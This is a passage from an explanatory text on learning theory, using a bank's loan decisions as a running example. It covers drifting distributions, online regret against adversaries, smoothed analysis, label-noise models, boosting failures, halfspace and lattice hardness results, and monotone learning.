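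For drift without a cycle, *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) adds the average discrepancy between the past distributions and the next one to the bound as a penalty. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference between a predictor's risk under one and its risk under the other, over all predictors in the class. The bank may weight past rounds unequally. If it weights only Saturdays, the discrepancy for next Saturday is zero, but it uses only a seventh of the data. Without a known cycle, the penalty depends on labels that the bank does not yet have, as λ did in domain adaptation.

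### An opponent who chooses the inputs

The regret bound for weighted experts grows with ln(N), where N is the number of experts, so it is vacuous for an infinite class. A small VC dimension is enough for learning from IID data, but it does not guarantee low regret when an opponent chooses the data, as the class of cut-offs on a single number shows.

Scale incomes to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that borrowers default exactly when their income is below some cut-off. The opponent first sends an applicant with income 0.5. If the bank predicts default, the opponent has the applicant repay, so the cut-off is at most 0.5, and the next applicant has income 0.25. If the bank predicts repayment, the applicant defaults, so the cut-off is above 0.5, and the next applicant has income 0.75. Each round halves the interval in which the cut-off can lie. The bank is wrong every time, although some cut-off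 agrees with every outcome so far. Randomising its predictions can at best halve the bank's expected number of mistakes, since the opponent can always choose the outcome to which the bank gave the lower probability.

The Littlestone dimension of a class measures how long an opponent can continue in this way. The opponent's possible inputs form a tree, in which the label given at each node determines the next input. The dimension is the greatest depth of a complete tree in which, for every path, some predictor in the class gives all the labels along it. The VC dimension is the same quantity for trees that have the same input at every node of a level, so it is never larger than the Littlestone dimension. For cut-offs, the VC dimension is 1, while the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) gives the best achievable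 regret against an unrestricted opponent as √(T × Littlestone dimension), up to logarithmic factors.

Rakhlin's *Online Methods in Machine Learning* relates the difference between online learning and learning from IID data to uniform convergence, which means that averages approach their expected values for all predictors in the class at once. Learning from IID data requires this for independent draws, and online learning requires it for martingales, which is harder in general. For many classes, both settings have the same rates.

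The halving opponent also needs incomes of unlimited precision. If incomes are whole kroner up to one million, there are only about a million cut-offs. A bank that follows the majority of the cut-offs still consistent with the record eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. If no cut-off is perfect, the bank can treat the million cut-offs as experts, and its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 263. Coarse inputs can therefore make an infinite Littlestone dimension finite, though a class with many attributes may be enormous even after rounding.

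### Opponents with imperfect aim

Smoothed analysis limits the opponent's precision directly. In each round the opponent chooses a distribution, and the input is drawn from it at random. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs has more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1 the inputs are uniform, and as σ approaches 0 the opponent can aim more and more precisely at a single point. With σ = 0.01 the opponent must spread the applicants' incomes over at least 1% of the range. After seven halvings, the interval where the bank is still unsure covers less than 1% of the range. As it shrinks further, more and more applicants fall outside it, where the bank knows the answer.

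*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) presents a regret bound based on VC dimension for opponents who fix all their distributions in advance, which makes the inputs independent but not necessarily identically distributed. The proof fails for an opponent who reacts to earlier inputs and predictions, because such an opponent can correlate the rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues solved this problem by comparing the opponent's inputs with a larger set of independent uniform ones.

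The comparison can use rejection sampling. In each round, we draw k uniform points and accept each with probability σ times the ratio of the opponent's density to the uniform one. An accepted point has exactly the opponent's distribution, and each draw has a chance σ of acceptance. For σ = 0.01, about 1,200 draws per round make it 95% certain that all 10,000 rounds contain an accepted point. The opponent's 10,000 inputs then lie among 12 million independent uniform points, however the opponent reacted. The learner can therefore replace the infinite class with a fine grid of cut-offs and run weighted experts on the grid. The grid is worse than the full class only for inputs that fall between a cut-off and its neighbour on the grid, and few of the opponent's inputs can fall there because few of the uniform points do.

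For a class of VC dimension d, the resulting regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

√(T·d·ln(T/(dσ))) + d·ln(T/(dσ)).

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. For cut-offs with T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, the formula without the omitted factors gives a regret of 386, or 0.039 a round. The opponent may still choose any labels, since only the inputs must be smooth.

Smoothness is an assumption about the data, and it depends on a reference distribution. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) allows reference distributions other than the uniform one, and notes that it matters whether the learner knows which one applies. Measurement error may blur an income or a sensor reading enough to justify assuming smoothness. The assumption is harder to justify when a fraudster can type any number into an application form.

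Another approach is to measure how adversarial the sequence turns out to be. In *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2022) again let nature choose a new distribution each round, but the distribution need not be smooth. The learner adjusts numerical coefficients under a convex loss, whose gradient describes how fast the loss changes as each coefficient changes. Let s be the typical random spread of the gradient within a round, and v the typical change in its average from one round to the next. If the expected losses curve only gradually, the leading term of their bound is proportional to (s + v)√T, and they prove a lower bound of the same form.

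v is zero for IID data, and s is zero for a fully adversarial sequence. In the bank's weekly cycle, the average gradient changes only twice in 700 loans. Since v is the root-mean-square change over all 700 loans, it is about 5% of the size of one of those changes, so the bound is often close to the IID one. The method also works when an opponent corrupts an otherwise IID sequence, because the extra regret grows only with the square root of the total corruption.

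### What a guarantee for every sequence is worth

Langford's *Learning Theory, by assumption* places online learning under "No assumptions". This is accurate in that the theory assumes nothing about where the data come from, at least for a finite set of experts. But the proof requires bounded losses and an outcome in every round. The second condition fails for a bank, which never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even when both conditions hold, low regret may be of little use.

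One reason is that the best fixed predictor may be poor. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the outcome drifts steadily from 0 to 1. In round t of T, the outcome is drawn uniformly between (t − 1)/T and t/T, and the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome. Over 10,000 rounds, the best fixed forecast is about 0.5 and loses about 2,500 in total, while a forecaster who follows the drift loses about 0.25. Regret is measured against the best fixed forecast, so a forecaster who also loses about 2,500 has about zero regret.

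*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents a family of methods that show especially clearly how a forecaster can have a good record without foresight. In defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, the forecaster chooses each forecast to offset past errors, whatever happens next. Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1, and the goal is for the average forecast to match the average outcome. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and forecasts 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. After the first round, this means repeating the last outcome. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T on any sequence, but if the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, every forecast after the first is wrong.

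The same approach limits how far the bank's total squared loss can exceed that of any of N experts. For each expert, the bank subtracts the expert's total loss from its own, doubles the difference and takes the exponential. The sum of these exponentials starts at N. Before each round, the bank looks for a forecast at which default and repayment would give the same sum, and if none exists it forecasts 0 or 1. Hoeffding's lemma implies that the sum never rises. Over any number of rounds, the bank's total loss therefore exceeds no expert's by more than ln(N)/2, which is 2.3 for 100 experts. By online-to-batch conversion, the excess risk on n IID examples is at most ln(N)/n in expectation, a rate that Perdomo and Recht describe as optimal.

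Perdomo and Recht's example of predicting quantiles is less encouraging. Suppose a bank must announce an upper limit on each month's losses, and its supervisor checks that losses stay below the limit in 90% of months. The bank can pass without looking at its losses by announcing an infinite limit in nine months out of ten and an impossibly low one in the tenth. A more demanding test would check how often losses stay below the limit within separate groups of months, including groups defined by the forecast. Perdomo and Recht give an algorithm that meets such a test, provided the opponent cannot concentrate outcomes too sharply.

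Low regret does not even ensure that forecasts are right on average. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) constructs a counterexample from a repeating cycle. In a version for the bank, a branch's cash falls by 2 million kroner every weekday and rises by 5 million every weekend day. The best fixed forecast is zero change, with an average squared error of 10. A forecaster who is exactly right on weekdays but predicts a rise of about 10.9 million on each weekend day has the same average squared error, and therefore zero regret. Yet its forecasts are too high by about 1.7 million a day on average, however long the cycle runs.

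Finally, the opponent may react to the learner. The theorems for weighted experts and defensive forecasting still hold in this case, even if the opponent sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. But regret is calculated by scoring every expert on the sequence that occurred, and a different policy might have produced a different sequence. Suppose the bank can thoroughly check either online or branch applications each day, and chooses by tossing a coin. A fraudster who uses each channel on half the days is caught about half the time. On that record, "always check online" would also have caught about half the attempts, so the bank has almost no regret. But if the bank had followed that rule, the fraudster would have moved to the branches and never been caught.

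## Theory of noisy labels

The guarantees for ERM and for weighted experts hold for any labels. If there is no noise, so that some predictor in the class is always right, a learner needs far fewer examples and often far less computing time. Milder assumptions about noise preserve part of this advantage.

### What a perfect predictor saves

Suppose that one of the bank's 1,000 predictors is never wrong. The bank can then discard any predictor that gets even one file wrong. Call a predictor bad if its risk is above 0.05. A bad predictor gets each file right with probability at most 0.95, so it survives n independent files with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which is at most exp(−0.05n). By the union bound,

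P(some bad predictor survives) ≤ 1,000 · exp(−0.05n).

The right-hand side falls to 5% at n = ln(1,000/0.05)/0.05, or about 200 loans. Without the assumption, the earlier argument requires about 8,480 loans to bring ERM within 0.05 of the best predictor, because every empirical risk must be accurate to within 0.025.

The difference grows with the accuracy required. Halving ε doubles the number of loans needed in the noise-free case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) gives the same rates for infinite classes. Up to logarithmic factors, a class of VC dimension v needs v/ε examples without noise and v/ε² in the agnostic case. If the class contains a perfect predictor, the bank can rule out any predictor that makes a single mistake. Otherwise it has to compare error frequencies, whose random fluctuations shrink only as one over the square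 root of the sample size.

A very small amount of noise does little harm. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the probability that a batch of 200 files has no wrong labels is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li used this fact to adapt learners designed for noise-free data to data with a little noise. As Balcan and Haghtalab describe the method, the learner draws many small batches, looks for a perfect predictor on each, and tests the results on fresh examples. The method works if the best predictor's error is at most a small constant times ε/v. At an error rate of 20%, the probability that a batch of 200 files has no wrong labels is only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

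### Noise models

Theorists have defined several kinds of noise between perfect labels and arbitrary ones. The usual order, from mild to severe, is as follows.

- **Random classification noise.** Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. A clerk who mistypes one outcome in five, whatever the loan, produces noise of this kind.
- **Massart noise.** The probability of a flip may vary with the input, but it never exceeds a cap below one half. The clerk may make more mistakes on restructured loans than on ordinary ones, as long as most labels for every kind of loan are right.
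- **Agnostic labels.** The labels may bear any relation to the inputs. A branch may record all its restructured loans as repaid, or the class may simply contain no good rule.
- **Malicious noise.** With some probability β, an adversary who knows the learner's method replaces the whole example, input and label together. A fraudster who plants invented loan files is an adversary of this kind.

Checking which model fits a dataset is a separate problem, as is measuring how many labels are wrong in practice.

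### Random flips

Let e be a predictor's true error, meaning how often it disagrees with the correct label. Its prediction disagrees with the recorded label if it is right and the label has flipped, or if it is wrong and the label has not. The observed error is therefore

(1 − e)·η + e·(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)·e.

At a flip rate of 0.2, predictors with true errors of 5% and 10% appear to have errors of 23% and 26%. The better predictor still has the lower measured error, so ERM remains a sensible method, but the gap has shrunk from five percentage points to three. At a flip rate of 0.45, the gap would be half a point.

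How many more files does the bank need? Suppose the true rule f is in the class, and compare it with a predictor h of true error e. ERM can prefer h only if at least half the labels have flipped among the files on which f and h disagree. For any λ > 0, the average over one file of exp(λ × (loss of f − loss of h)) is

1 − e + e·[(1 − η)·exp(−λ) + η·exp(λ)].

The best choice of λ reduces this to 1 − e·(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))). Applying Markov's inequality as in Hoeffding's proof shows that h does at least as well as f on n files with probability at most exp(−ne·(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))). At η = 0.2, the factor 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) equals 0.2, so the bank needs five times as many files as in the noise-free case, or about 1,000. At η = 0.45, it needs about 39,500. The number still grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

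The same bound holds under Massart noise if η is the cap on the flip rate. But Massart noise can change how predictors other than the true rule rank by error. Suppose one predictor is wrong on 10% of loans, all with reliable labels, and another is wrong on 15%, all with a flip rate of 0.4. The first predictor's observed error is 10 percentage points above the true rule's, and the second's is 3 points above, so the worse predictor looks better. The true rule still has the lowest observed error, because most labels are right for every kind of loan. But if the class does not contain the true rule, ERM may choose a worse predictor over a better one.

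ERM can be impractical because a large class may take too long to search, and some fast methods that work on clean data fail as soon as one label is wrong. The lecture notes *Learning with Classification Noise* give the example of learning a conjunction. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes any that a positive example violates. If borrowers default exactly when they have no steady job and are already in arrears, a single repaid loan mislabelled as a default can make the learner delete "no steady job".

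The notes repair the method by using frequencies instead of single examples. Suppose 60% of borrowers have a steady job and none of them default. With a flip rate η of 0.2, 12% of all files will show a steady job and a default. Now suppose half of all borrowers violate an irrelevant condition, "rents a home", and 5% of all borrowers own a home and default. The observed figure is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45%, or 13%. The observed figures are close, but the bank can recover the true ones by subtracting η times the share of borrowers who violate the condition and dividing the result by 1 − 2η. This gives 0% and 5%, so the bank keeps "no steady job" and deletes "rents a home". If the bank doesn't know η, it can try a fine grid of values and keep the predictor that performs best in testing.

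Kearns generalised this idea as the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples but can ask for the approximate probability of any easily checked event. Any class that can be learned efficiently in this model can also be learned efficiently when labels are flipped at random. According to the lecture notes, almost every practical method has a statistical query version, including gradient descent and the usual ways of growing decision trees. The main exception is learning parity functions.

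### Boosting

A method that converts easily to statistical queries may still fail on noisy labels in its ordinary form. Boosting combines many weak predictors into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, codes the label y as +1 or −1 and chooses the weights to minimise the average of exp(−y × vote). This loss is convex, which makes it easier to minimise than zero-one loss. But Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010) that random label flips can ruin the resulting classifier.

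Their construction needs only two weak predictors and four examples, all with the true label +1. The pairs below give the two predictors' scores on each example, with Long and Servedio's small parameter set to 0.05:

- one easy example, (1, 0);
- one "puller", (0.05, 0.25);
- two identical "penalisers", (0.05, −0.05).

The first predictor is right on all four examples, and without noise AdaBoost eventually classifies them all correctly. Suppose instead that 20% of the labels are flipped, in a sample large enough to contain many copies of each example. A large vote for +1 on the easy example then produces a very large loss on its flipped copies, which limits the first predictor's weight. The total loss is smallest when the first predictor has a weight of about 0.79 and the second about 1.38. At these weights, the first predictor adds only 0.04 to the vote on the puller and on each penaliser.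 The second adds 0.34 on the puller and subtracts 0.07 on each penaliser, which reduces the total loss. The vote on each penaliser is therefore −0.03, and the combined predictor is wrong on half the examples.

Long and Servedio prove that such a dataset exists for every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, and for a broad class of convex losses that includes those of AdaBoost and LogitBoost. Stopping early or limiting the total weight does not prevent the failure. However, a modest test set with equally noisy labels would still expose the problem, because by the flip-rate formula the boosted predictor has an observed error of 50%, against 20% for the first predictor alone. The example also depends on adding up the two scores. A small decision tree could separate the three distinct points and give each its majority label. Long and Servedio point to boosting methods outside the convex framework, based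 on branching programs, that provably tolerate random flips.

### Corrupted examples

When labels are flipped at random, more data can make the error as small as desired, even at a flip rate of 0.45. Kearns and Li proved that under malicious noise, a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the corruption rate β is below ε/(1 + ε), no matter how much data or computation it has.

An adversary can make two different rules produce the same data. Suppose that 5% of genuine applicants share one profile, and that two rules in the class agree on everyone else. Under the first rule these applicants default, and under the second they repay. Whichever rule is true, the adversary submits files with this profile and the opposite label. If these make up a share β = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of all files, genuine and false files with this profile are equally common, since 95.2% × 5% is also 4.8%.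 The bank then sees the same data under either rule, so whatever it predicts for this profile, it is wrong on 5% of genuine applicants under one of them.

If an adversary corrupts a fraction β of the files, the unavoidable error is β/(1 − β), or about 11% when β is 10%. An adversary that could choose which 10% of labels to flip would do more damage, although it could not invent inputs. It could flip half the labels in a group that makes up 20% of the borrowers, and the data would not show which half was genuine. The agnostic model allows such labels, and its guarantee still holds only because it measures error against the recorded labels. If the true rule disagrees with 10% of the records, a predictor that also disagrees with 10% of them can disagree with the true rule on 20% of loans.

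### Running times for halfspaces

Learning takes computing time as well as examples. Many credit scores are halfspaces, which add up weighted attributes and predict default if the total exceeds a cut-off. Without noise, finding a halfspace that fits every file is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With agnostic labels and no assumption about the inputs, even a nearly perfect halfspace can be hard to find. Balcan and Haghtalab cite a proof by Guruswami and Raghavendra that, when some halfspace has error at most ε, finding one with error noticeably below one half is NP-hard.

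Researchers therefore often assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with d independent bell-curve attributes. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) compares the running times needed to get within ε of the best halfspace through the origin under this assumption. In the results below, O and Ω hide constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithmic ones.

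| Labels | Time that suffices | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, rate below ½ | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | |
| Massart, cap a fixed distance below ½ | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | |
| Massart, rates up to ½ itself | d^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε) | d^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| Agnostic | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |

With 100 attributes, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constants set to 1, the agnostic bound is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, steps. The lower bound for Massart noise with rates up to one half is about 40,000.

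The running time for agnostic learning comes from polynomial regression. A halfspace jumps from one answer to the other at its boundary, and no low-degree polynomial follows that jump everywhere. But Gaussian inputs rarely lie far from the centre, so a polynomial that fits well on average is good enough. The learner fits one by minimising the average absolute error, then picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes. A polynomial of degree k in d attributes has roughly dᵏ coefficients, and the required degree rises steeply as ε falls.

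A bank that accepts a weaker guarantee can use a polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi, Balcan and Long, cited by Goel and colleagues, whose error is at most a constant times that of the best halfspace, plus ε. This guarantee is useful if the best halfspace misclassifies 1% of loans, but may be worthless if it misclassifies 30%. Awasthi, Balcan and Long also handle malicious noise at corruption rates up to a constant times ε, a case that Goel and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

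The Massart result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. For arbitrary inputs, the polynomial-time algorithms that Goel and colleagues cite guarantee only that the error is at most the cap on the flip rate plus ε. If the flip rate reaches 40% for a few rare loans but only 2% of all labels are wrong, the best halfspace may have an observed error of 2%, while the guarantee allows an error slightly above 40%.

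### Lower bounds that rest on lattice problems

The lower bounds in the table need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to statistical query algorithms and do not rule out a faster algorithm of another kind. For agnostic halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, Goel and colleagues also cite bounds that cover every algorithm, assuming that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. The task in LWE is to recover a secret list of n numbers from many linear equations modulo a fixed number. Each equation has a small random error, and without these errors school algebra would recover the list.

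Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005. A later version of his paper, *On Lattices, Learning with Errors (2024)*, states that an efficient LWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating two standard problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One problem concerns the shortest distance between grid points.

In the hard cases, the labels either are coin tosses or contain a hidden pattern that lets some halfspace predict them slightly better than chance. If LWE is hard, no fast algorithm can tell the two cases apart. An agnostic learner could, because its error would fall below 50% only when the pattern was present, so a sufficiently fast agnostic learner would break LWE.

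On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal Claude model. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that structured lattices have algebraic properties that generic lattices lack and that make encryption more efficient. The new algorithm exploits that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, puts the algorithm's running time at n^O(log n) for lattices of fixed rank, where n is the size of each structured component. That is far below exponential, but the attack is still far too slow to break the encryption standards in use.

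The bounds for noisy labels depend on ordinary LWE, whose equations lack this structure, so the attack does not affect them. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. According to the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026), in *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, one of them gives a quantum reduction to LWE from the problem of finding an approximately shortest vector, so a fast LWE solver would solve one more problem that researchers believe to be hard. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG also regards the results as evidence that unstructured systems are secure.

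CIRG mentions separate classical attacks that use OpenAI's recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. These attacks run slightly faster than exponential time and also apply to structured lattices. Even a similar attack on ordinary LWE would not by itself refute the usual assumption of subexponential hardness, which requires only that the solution time grow at least as fast as 2^(nᶜ) for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

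## Theory of simple targets and convenient inputs

The guarantee for empirical risk minimization (ERM) is useful only if the class contains a good predictor and is small enough to learn from the available data. Theorists usually meet both requirements by assuming the target has a simple form, and some also assume a convenient distribution for the inputs.

### Why a learner needs a restricted class

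Suppose three yes/no attributes fully determine whether a borrower defaults. There are eight possible profiles, and the bank knows the outcome for six. The other two can have any of four pairs of outcomes. Whatever the bank predicts for them, it is right about both in one case, about one in two cases and about neither in one case. Averaged over the four cases, every learning method is wrong about these profiles half the time. This is a small version of the "no free lunch" theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) rejects some researchers' reading of them as proof that no learning method is better than any other. Treating all four cases as equally probable amounts to assuming that known outcomes reveal nothing about unknown ones. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) also takes a class of predictors as input and chooses the one with the fewest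 mistakes on the data. Relative to any given class, it provably does better than choosing the predictor with the most mistakes. The proof doesn't justify the choice of class, so the bank needs other reasons for it.

### "And" functions and decision lists

Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, introduce PAC learning with the elimination algorithm for "and" functions, the same one that a single wrong label can mislead. Take four attributes and five correctly labelled files:

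| File | Steady job | In arrears | Rents home | Married | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no | defaulted |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | defaulted |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes | defaulted |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | repaid |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | repaid |

Each attribute gives two possible conditions, such as "married" and "unmarried". The learner starts with all eight and deletes every condition that a defaulter does not meet. File 1 leaves "no steady job", "in arrears", "rents" and "unmarried". File 2 removes "unmarried", and file 3 removes "rents". The remaining rule, "no steady job and in arrears", fits all five files, although the learner did not use the two repaid loans.

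If the target really is an "and", every defaulter meets all its conditions, so the learner never deletes a true one. Its only possible mistake is to keep a superfluous condition and therefore miss some defaults. With n attributes there are 2n conditions. Call a condition harmful if more than a fraction ε/(2n) of defaulters violate it. A harmful condition survives B random defaulters with probability at most exp(−Bε/(2n)), and the union bound over all 2n conditions gives

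B = (2n/ε) · (ln(2n) + ln(1/δ)).

With 20 attributes, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 5,350 defaults. Counting all 3.5 billion conjunctions and using the argument for a perfect predictor reduces the figure to 500. Kearns and colleagues also cite a result that, for short rules, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes if the learner uses both defaults and repayments. They concede that "and" functions are probably too crude for the real world, because every condition must hold for every positive example.

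The same algorithm learns "or" functions. "Default if A or B" is equivalent to "repay if neither A nor B", so the learner can run it on the repaid loans.

Ronald Rivest introduced decision lists in 1987. A bank's list might be:

1. If the borrower has a guarantor, predict repayment.
2. Otherwise, if the borrower is in arrears, predict default.
3. Otherwise, if the borrower has a steady job, predict repayment.
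4. Otherwise, predict default.

The order of the rules matters. A borrower in arrears who has a guarantor counts as safe because the guarantor rule comes first. An "and" of several conditions is a special case in which each rule except the last checks one condition and predicts repayment if it fails.

To learn a list, the bank looks for a condition whose files all have the same outcome, makes it the first rule, sets those files aside and repeats the search on the rest. If some list fits all the files, the search always succeeds, because the first rule in that list that applies to any remaining file provides such a condition. No earlier rule applies to the remaining files, so all those that meet the condition have the outcome the rule predicts. There are fewer than 10³¹ such lists on 20 attributes, so about 1,500 loans are enough for a risk of 5% with 95% confidence. As with elimination, one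 wrong label can make the method fail, because it can leave no condition whose files all have the same outcome. Practical versions therefore accept conditions that are nearly always right.

### Monotone targets

Monotonicity is a much weaker assumption, but with a single numerical attribute it is enough to learn from few examples. If a rise in income never changes the answer from repayment to default, the target is a cut-off. Without noise, the bank can set its cut-off at the highest income of any defaulter it has seen. Its risk exceeds ε only if none of its n loans falls in the range just below the true cut-off that contains a fraction ε of borrowers. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so about 60 loans are enough for a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

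Monotonicity also helps when income makes default more or less likely without determining it. Suppose four equally large income groups, from poorest to richest, have default rates of 30%, 10%, 20% and 5%. The best-fitting curve that never rises replaces the two middle rates with their average, 15%. Even if the true curve isn't smooth, the average squared error of such a fit shrinks like n^(−2/3), where n is the sample size, so eight times as much data reduces it to a quarter.

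With two numerical attributes, this advantage disappears for arbitrary inputs. Suppose that risk rises with debt and falls with income, and that the bank's applicants with higher incomes always have larger debts. Of any two applicants, each is then riskier on one attribute and safer on the other, so any assignment of outcomes is consistent with monotonicity. Because this holds for any number of such applicants, the VC dimension is infinite.

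The same class becomes learnable when the inputs are uniformly distributed. If we scale both attributes to lie between 0 and 1 and divide the resulting square into 40 × 40 cells, the boundary between default and repayment crosses at most 79 of the 1,600 cells, because it never reverses direction along either axis. A bank that knows the answer in all the remaining cells is wrong on less than 5% of uniformly distributed applicants. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

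Yes/no attributes have the same problem. If every attribute is coded so that "on" means riskier, then under monotonicity, switching one on never turns a default into a repayment. With 20 attributes, 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible profiles have exactly ten attributes on. Switching on further attributes never turns one of these profiles into another, so they can have any combination of labels. The VC dimension is therefore at least 184,756, and the noise-free rate of v/ε gives about 3.7 million files for a risk of 5%, more than three times the number of possible profiles.

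Uniform inputs help much less here than in the square. *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions* (Blum, Burch and Langford, 1998) analyses a learner that chooses among three predictors: always default, always repay, and default when at least half the attributes are on. On uniform inputs with n attributes, the best of the three has an error of at most 1/2 − 0.04/√n for every monotone target. With 100 attributes this bound is 49.6%, barely below the 50% error of random guessing.

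The proof groups profiles by the number of attributes that are on. Monotonicity implies that the share of profiles that default never falls from one group to the next. If half of all profiles default, the Kruskal-Katona theorem from combinatorics sets a minimum for how much this share rises, and the rise makes the majority rule more accurate. If the overall share of defaults is far from half, one of the two constant predictors is accurate enough.

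Blum and colleagues also proved that hardly any improvement is possible. With a polynomial number of examples, no algorithm can guarantee an advantage over guessing of larger order than log(n)/√n, even with unlimited computing time and the freedom to choose which profiles are labelled. In their hard cases, an enormous number of attribute combinations are chosen at random, and a borrower defaults if every attribute in at least one of them is on. The labelled profiles rule out or confirm only a small part of these combinations, so the outcome for a typical new profile remains nearly a coin toss.

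### A hardness result that lost its assumption

Lee, Malkin and colleagues (2009) point out that this lower bound concerns targets too complex for any circuit of polynomial size. It leaves open whether short monotone formulas, built from "and" and "or" without negation, are easier to learn. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* that they are not, if the input distribution is arbitrary. Learning such formulas of size n on n attributes then takes time n^Ω(log n), even if the learner may output a considerably larger monotone circuit. With 1,000 attributes and the hidden constant set to 1, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

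Their theorem assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the problem 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some setting of m yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, including those that make random choices, needs time at least 2^(cm).

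The proof converts a 3-SAT problem into a learning problem with about N = 2^√m attributes. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, a short monotone formula labels every example correctly. If it has none, even much larger monotone circuits do hardly better than guessing. A learner could therefore tell the two cases apart, and one that ran in time N^(a·log N) for a very small a would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(a·m), which the hypothesis rules out.

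OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm as 2^O(m·log log m/√(log m)), up to a polynomial factor. For any c > 0, the exponent is below cm once m is large enough. The algorithm is deterministic, so it also refutes the randomised hypothesis, and the theorem no longer shows that learning monotone formulas is hard.

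Learning them may still be hard. Fortnow notes that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true, and the refutation has no practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

Part of the argument also holds under a weaker assumption. The conversion from 3-SAT remains valid, so a polynomial-time learner for monotone formulas would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(√m), far faster than the new algorithm. Anyone who believes 3-SAT cannot be solved that quickly still has reason to think no such learner exists. Cavalar and colleagues also cite older hardness results for monotone circuits that rest on cryptographic assumptions, and others that need no assumption but apply only to statistical query algorithms.

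### Learners that never get worse with more data

"Monotone" has a second, unrelated meaning in learning theory. A learner is monotone in this sense if its expected risk never rises when it receives another example. ERM can fail to be monotone even on IID data.

Suppose a bank can approve every applicant or refuse every applicant. Approving a borrower who defaults costs 1, and refusing one who would have repaid costs 0.4. If 20% of borrowers default, approving everyone costs 0.20 per applicant, and refusing everyone costs 0.32. One default costs more than refusing two borrowers who would have repaid (0.8), but less than refusing three (1.2). With a sample of up to three files, ERM therefore chooses to refuse everyone if the sample contains at least one default.

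| Files | Chance that ERM refuses everyone | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.224 |
| 2 | 36.0% | 0.243 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 0.259 |
| 4 | 18.1% | 0.222 |

The second and third files make the bank worse off on average, and the fourth makes it better off because ERM now needs two defaults to refuse everyone. This is consistent with ERM's guarantee, which sets an upper limit on risk. The limit falls steadily as the sample grows, but the risk can go up or down while staying under it.

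A simple remedy is to train a new predictor as data arrive but switch to it only if it is clearly better on held-out files. Tom Viering, Alexander Mey and Marco Loog showed in 2020 that this makes a rise in risk improbable at each step. In 1996, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi had asked whether any learner could be monotone, avoiding such rises entirely, for every distribution and also approach the lowest possible risk as the sample grows. Vladimir Pestov constructed one in 2021 for yes/no labels. In 2022, Olivier Bousquet and colleagues showed how to convert any classification algorithm into a monotone one with similar performance. All these methods assume IID data, and if the distribution drifts, adding old files can make any of them worse.

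### Parity functions

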